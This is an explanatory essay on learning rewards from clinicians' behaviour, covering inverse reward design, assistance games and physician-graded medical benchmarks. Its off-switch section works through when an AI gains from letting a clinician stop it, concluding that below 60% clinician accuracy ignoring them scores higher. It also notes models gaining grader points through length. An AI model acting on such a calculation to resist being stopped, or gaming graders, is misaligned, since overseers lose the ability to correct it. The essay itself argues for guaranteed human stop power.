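Companies that build language models and researchers who build robots also try to learn people's preferences from behaviour and judgements that contain mistakes. Hospitals have an easier task in some ways, because clinicians are trained and hospitals can measure some results of their decisions, such as deaths. But clinicians act for patients whose wishes may differ from their own, and the records leave out much of what the clinicians saw.

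### Which lessons apply outside medicine

A program can predict experts' actions well without having learned their aims. In the low-blood-pressure records, two rewards that differed on lactate matched clinicians' actions equally well. Analysts have some reason to assume that clinicians' choices serve sensible aims, because clinicians are trained. They have less reason to assume this about someone scrolling through videos late at night, so that person's aims are probably even harder to infer.

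Finding a mistake that experts share requires evidence that doesn't come from those experts. Researchers counted later deaths to show that emergency physicians were missing high-risk patients. Many language model tasks, such as advising on a family quarrel, have no comparable measure, so shared mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

The people who supply the evidence may not be the people the system serves. Someone who chooses songs for themselves fills both roles, but clinicians choose treatments for patients, and paid raters judge answers meant for users. Yu, Healey and colleagues describe how OpenAI refined InstructGPT, an early language model, with a team of about 40 contractors. Some wrote example answers, and others ranked the model's answers. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions became the reward. Like clinicians, such raters judge on behalf of other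 people, but they may have no training in the subject.

Missing information can also make good judgement look bad. This matters more when a rater reads one conversation and knows nothing else about the user than when cameras in a laboratory record everything a robot's teacher can see.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward with certain situations in mind, and the program then meets others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a program should treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's true goal. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

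P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

This is the noisy-choice rule applied to the designer, with β setting how good the designer is at writing rewards. The program uses the written reward to infer the probability of each possible true reward. If two true rewards would have led to the same behaviour in testing, the tests provide no evidence for one over the other.

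In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and forgets that it might meet lava. The tests give no information about how bad lava is, so the robot considers several possibilities and plans for the worst. In simulations, it entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each hour at normal blood pressure and tests the reward on patients receiving familiar drugs. A new drug adds 10 hours but causes nerve damage, which no test patient had. The reward ignores nerve damage, so the drug scores +10. If the right penalty for the damage is equally likely to be 0, 5 or 20 points, the drug is worth 10, 5 or −10, an average of about +1.7. A program that maximised the average would recommend the drug, while one that planned for the worst case would reject it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues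 acknowledge that worst-case planning also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. In a hospital, these could include a new drug with a strange but harmless effect.

To use this method, a hospital would need to know which patients and treatments the designer had considered. For example, the AI Clinician's designers excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn by clinicians, so the system's survival reward is weak evidence about what such patients need.

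*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method also assumes the designer implicitly knows the true goal. A designer who wrongly believes that normal blood pressure always helps would see normal readings in testing and find nothing to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this kind of systematic error for later work.

### Keeping the program uncertain about the goal

In an *assistance game*, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine share one reward, which only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this model to show that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach the machine the reward.

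In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. The person's own two items are worth the most, 1.02, if both are staples. But a machine that expects expert behaviour would then infer a general preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their two items are worth 0.02 less, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50.

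Hospital records contain little of this deliberate teaching. Clinicians also shouldn't teach this way on the ward, because a patient would bear the small loss. They would have to use simulated cases, where they could choose examples that show how close a decision is.

Uncertainty about the goal can also give a machine a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person stop it. Its gain from waiting for the person is:

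gain = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's true value to the person, p(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and E is an average over the machine's probability distribution for U.

Suppose a program estimates that a treatment has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the patient and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. Waiting for approval from a clinician who always allows good treatments and stops harmful ones is worth 6, a gain of 4. If the clinician is right 80% of the time with both good and harmful treatments, the gain is 2, and at 60% it is zero. Below 60%, ignoring the clinician has the higher expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a driverless car, which shouldn't let a toddler travelling alone switch it off.

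The gain from waiting for the clinician also shrinks as the program becomes more certain. A program that had inferred the wrong reward with high confidence would calculate little benefit from waiting for a clinician who might make mistakes. A hospital should therefore guarantee the clinician's power to stop treatment, whatever the program calculates.

Clinics also have more than one person to satisfy. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves several people with different interests, who may try to mislead it. For example, a hospital that profits from surgery could choose surgery more often while the machine is learning. The paper explores how far people are discouraged from doing this when their bad choices also harm themselves. In medicine the deterrent may be weak, because patients bear much of the harm.

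Recent work has made assistance games easier to solve, within limits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who sees something hidden from the assistant, as a clinician sees signs that aren't in the record. Over many rounds, their algorithms guarantee the pair at least about 63% of the reward the best joint strategy would earn. They prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions when one step can resolve the machine's uncertainty. A single question to a patient might be enough for a simple choice, but would rarely be enough for a long illness.

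The machine still needs a realistic model of the person. In tests reported in *AssistanceZero* (2025), assistants helped simulated people build structures, and those trained with rational or noisily rational models of people performed worst. This is a reason for caution about relying on the noisy-choice rule in hospitals.

### Reading different kinds of evidence

Clinicians reveal their aims in more ways than by treating patients. They also compare options, correct a program's advice and sometimes stop the program altogether. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret all of these with one formula:

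P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is what the person chose, r is the reward, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person had. The function ψ translates each option into a course of treatment, because a reward can score a treatment but not the press of a button. In a clinic, the translation might look like this:

| Evidence | Options the clinician had | How the program reads the choice |
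|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every treatment available at the time | The recorded treatment |
| Comparison | Two courses of treatment shown together | The preferred course |
| Correction | Every possible change to the recommended dose | The plan with the new dose |
| Stopping the program | Stop it or let it continue | The plan so far, with no further action by the program |

Suppose a program recommends a high dose. If a clinician stops the program, that is evidence only that stopping is better than continuing. If the clinician halves the dose instead, that is evidence that half the dose is better than the full dose and any other change the clinician could have made.

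The analyst has to know which options the clinician actually had. Otherwise, as in the earlier example, a shortage of infusion pumps can look like a dislike of vasopressors. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the person can produce a worse reward than one a designer would write by hand.

In simulations, demonstrations were most useful early, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. A hospital could therefore start with treatment records and then ask clinicians for comparisons where the records don't clearly favor one option.

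### When several sources share one bias

Combining sources is attractive because a mistake in one may not appear in another. Jeon and colleagues do this by multiplying the probabilities that the formula gives for each piece of evidence. If three sources each favour waiting over testing by odds of 4 to 1, the combined odds are 64 to 1.

The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent given the true reward, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. If two of the sources repeat the third, the correct odds are still 4 to 1. Sources whose errors partly overlap still help, but by less than multiplication implies. All the sources must also concern the same goal, and the analyst needs to know roughly how reliable each one is.

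Medical sources are often not independent because they all depend on the same clinical decisions. Suppose 100 patients come to an emergency department with nausea, and 15 of them have a blocked heart artery. Physicians associate heart disease with chest pain, so they test only 20 of the patients, find 3 blockages, and miss the other 12.

An analyst then combines three sources. Physicians tested only one patient in five, so the treatment records suggest that they saw little value in testing. The outcome label, a recorded diagnosis of a blocked artery, gives a rate of 3% instead of 15%. Physicians who later rate the written notes see no diagnosis for the other 80 patients and approve of the decision not to test them. Because all three sources support less testing, the program becomes more confident, even though they all reflect the same missing tests.

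The analyst needs data that doesn't depend on the physicians' suspicion, such as deaths among all 100 patients or test results from a random sample. More ratings of the same notes wouldn't help. For a dispute about values, the equivalent would be asking patients directly.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* describes a reward learned from discharge summaries. The language model agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but the paper acknowledges that the reward may inherit biases from the way clinicians write notes. If a summary leaves out a complication, the model and the clinicians checking its scores can make the same mistake.

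Adding demonstrators can't repair every mistake either. In Kim and colleagues' method, if one error limit wrongly excludes the true reward, that reward stays excluded.

### Language models graded by physicians

Physicians can also state what they want by listing what a good answer should contain, as they did for HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might be that the answer includes advice to call an ambulance. A language model, GPT-4.1, then checks which criteria each answer meets.

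Written criteria are easier to inspect than an inferred reward, but physicians disagree about how to apply them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. The typical case had only two graders, and more graders would have produced disagreement in more cases.

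Differences between physicians in overall leniency explained 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case or due to chance. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict physicians did not cause the disagreement. The data can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from different values and how much from slips, because no physician graded the same case twice.

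Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Incomplete information is therefore a problem for written ratings as well as treatment records, although it explained only about 3% of the variation. Giving graders more context would help somewhat, but it would not resolve disputes like those in VALUEPRISM, where physicians disagreed about ethical priorities after reading the same facts.

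Borgohain and Mariathas found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, 55% to 75% of the time in both cases. This makes it a cheap substitute for another physician, but doesn't show that it would catch mistakes physicians share. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) also found that strong models came close to physicians' level of agreement. However, the models showed biases when grading and rarely declined to grade answers they might misgrade.

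Designers make further value judgements when they combine the criteria into a score. HealthBench lets an answer's strengths make up for its weaknesses, while ClinConsensus gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted criteria without explaining why one mattered more than another or linking them to medical evidence, so it generates criteria from guidelines. Using guidelines could correct outdated facts, but they often don't settle how to weigh a treatment's benefits against its burdens.

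A model can also gain points without giving better advice. HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the length of an answer can influence automated graders. Training a model on unadjusted scores might make its answers longer without improving care.

### When the model knows more than its raters

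On HealthBench, some models already score higher than the physicians whose judgements define success. In September 2024, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' answers. Physicians don't normally write chat answers, so this doesn't show that the models were better doctors. But it raises the question of what physicians' ratings can teach a model that knows more medicine than they do.

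Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the physicians who wrote the scoring criteria share an outdated belief that makes them wrong about 10. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90, while one that repeats what the physicians believe scores 100. Training on this score would reward the first model for replacing its correct answers to those 10 questions with the physicians' wrong ones.

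If the 10 mistakes were independent slips, a panel could correct most of them by majority vote. When three physicians are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that come from an outdated belief the whole panel shares.

One remedy is to have the model present its evidence, such as a recent trial, and then have physicians judge the answer again. They may be able to check an argument they wouldn't have thought of. Where possible, developers should also compare the model's predictions with patient outcomes, which don't depend on the physicians' beliefs.

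Greater medical knowledge doesn't give the model authority over patients' values. It may predict more accurately than any oncologist how long chemotherapy would extend Sal's life and how much suffering it would cause, but Sal still has to say whether living to see the grandchild is worth that suffering. If a physician's single rating combines the prediction with the value judgement, a developer can't replace one without changing the other. Asking about them separately would let the model correct the prediction and leave the choice to the patient.

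### Learning values from behaviour or debating them openly

Supporters of learning from experts argue that people can't write down everything they care about. An intensivist may forget to mention wanting a low dose, and the designer in the robot example forgot to account for lava. Experts' choices can reveal such aims, and clinicians make theirs under pressure, with consequences for patients. In their paper on assistance games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise against giving a machine any fixed purpose and favor building machines that are mathematically guaranteed to learn the right one over time.

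That conclusion assumes that someone knows the true reward, at least implicitly. In medicine, clinicians may not know what the patient wants, and patients may still be working it out. Designers also can't separate values from errors using behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, so they have to add assumptions about what clinicians value or how they err. Critics can reasonably ask designers to state and defend those assumptions.

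Yu, Healey and colleagues want medical AI to reflect patients' values explicitly, and their history of a kidney test shows how open debate can change a clinical formula. Until 2021, guidelines recommended estimating kidney function with a formula that adjusted for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy. In 2020, major hospitals began to challenge it, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force later recommended a formula without race, balancing accuracy against fairness. If a program had learned from clinicians' use of the old formula, nothing in its training would have led it to make that change.

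Open debate has weaknesses too. Patients' stated preferences can change with the wording of a question, and organised groups such as insurers may have more influence than patients. People can agree on general principles, such as respect for autonomy, without agreeing on how many days of nausea an extra week of life is worth. Clinicians' choices may be useful evidence about such trade-offs, provided patients can reject the result.

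The stronger position is to use expert behaviour to suggest aims and weights, but to decide openly whose interests count and which habits to correct. Deciding openly requires a reward that people can inspect. Critics of the kidney formula could point to a single published term and ask for its removal. They could not find such a term in a reward spread across a neural network, so its designers would have to show the public what it recommends in particular cases.
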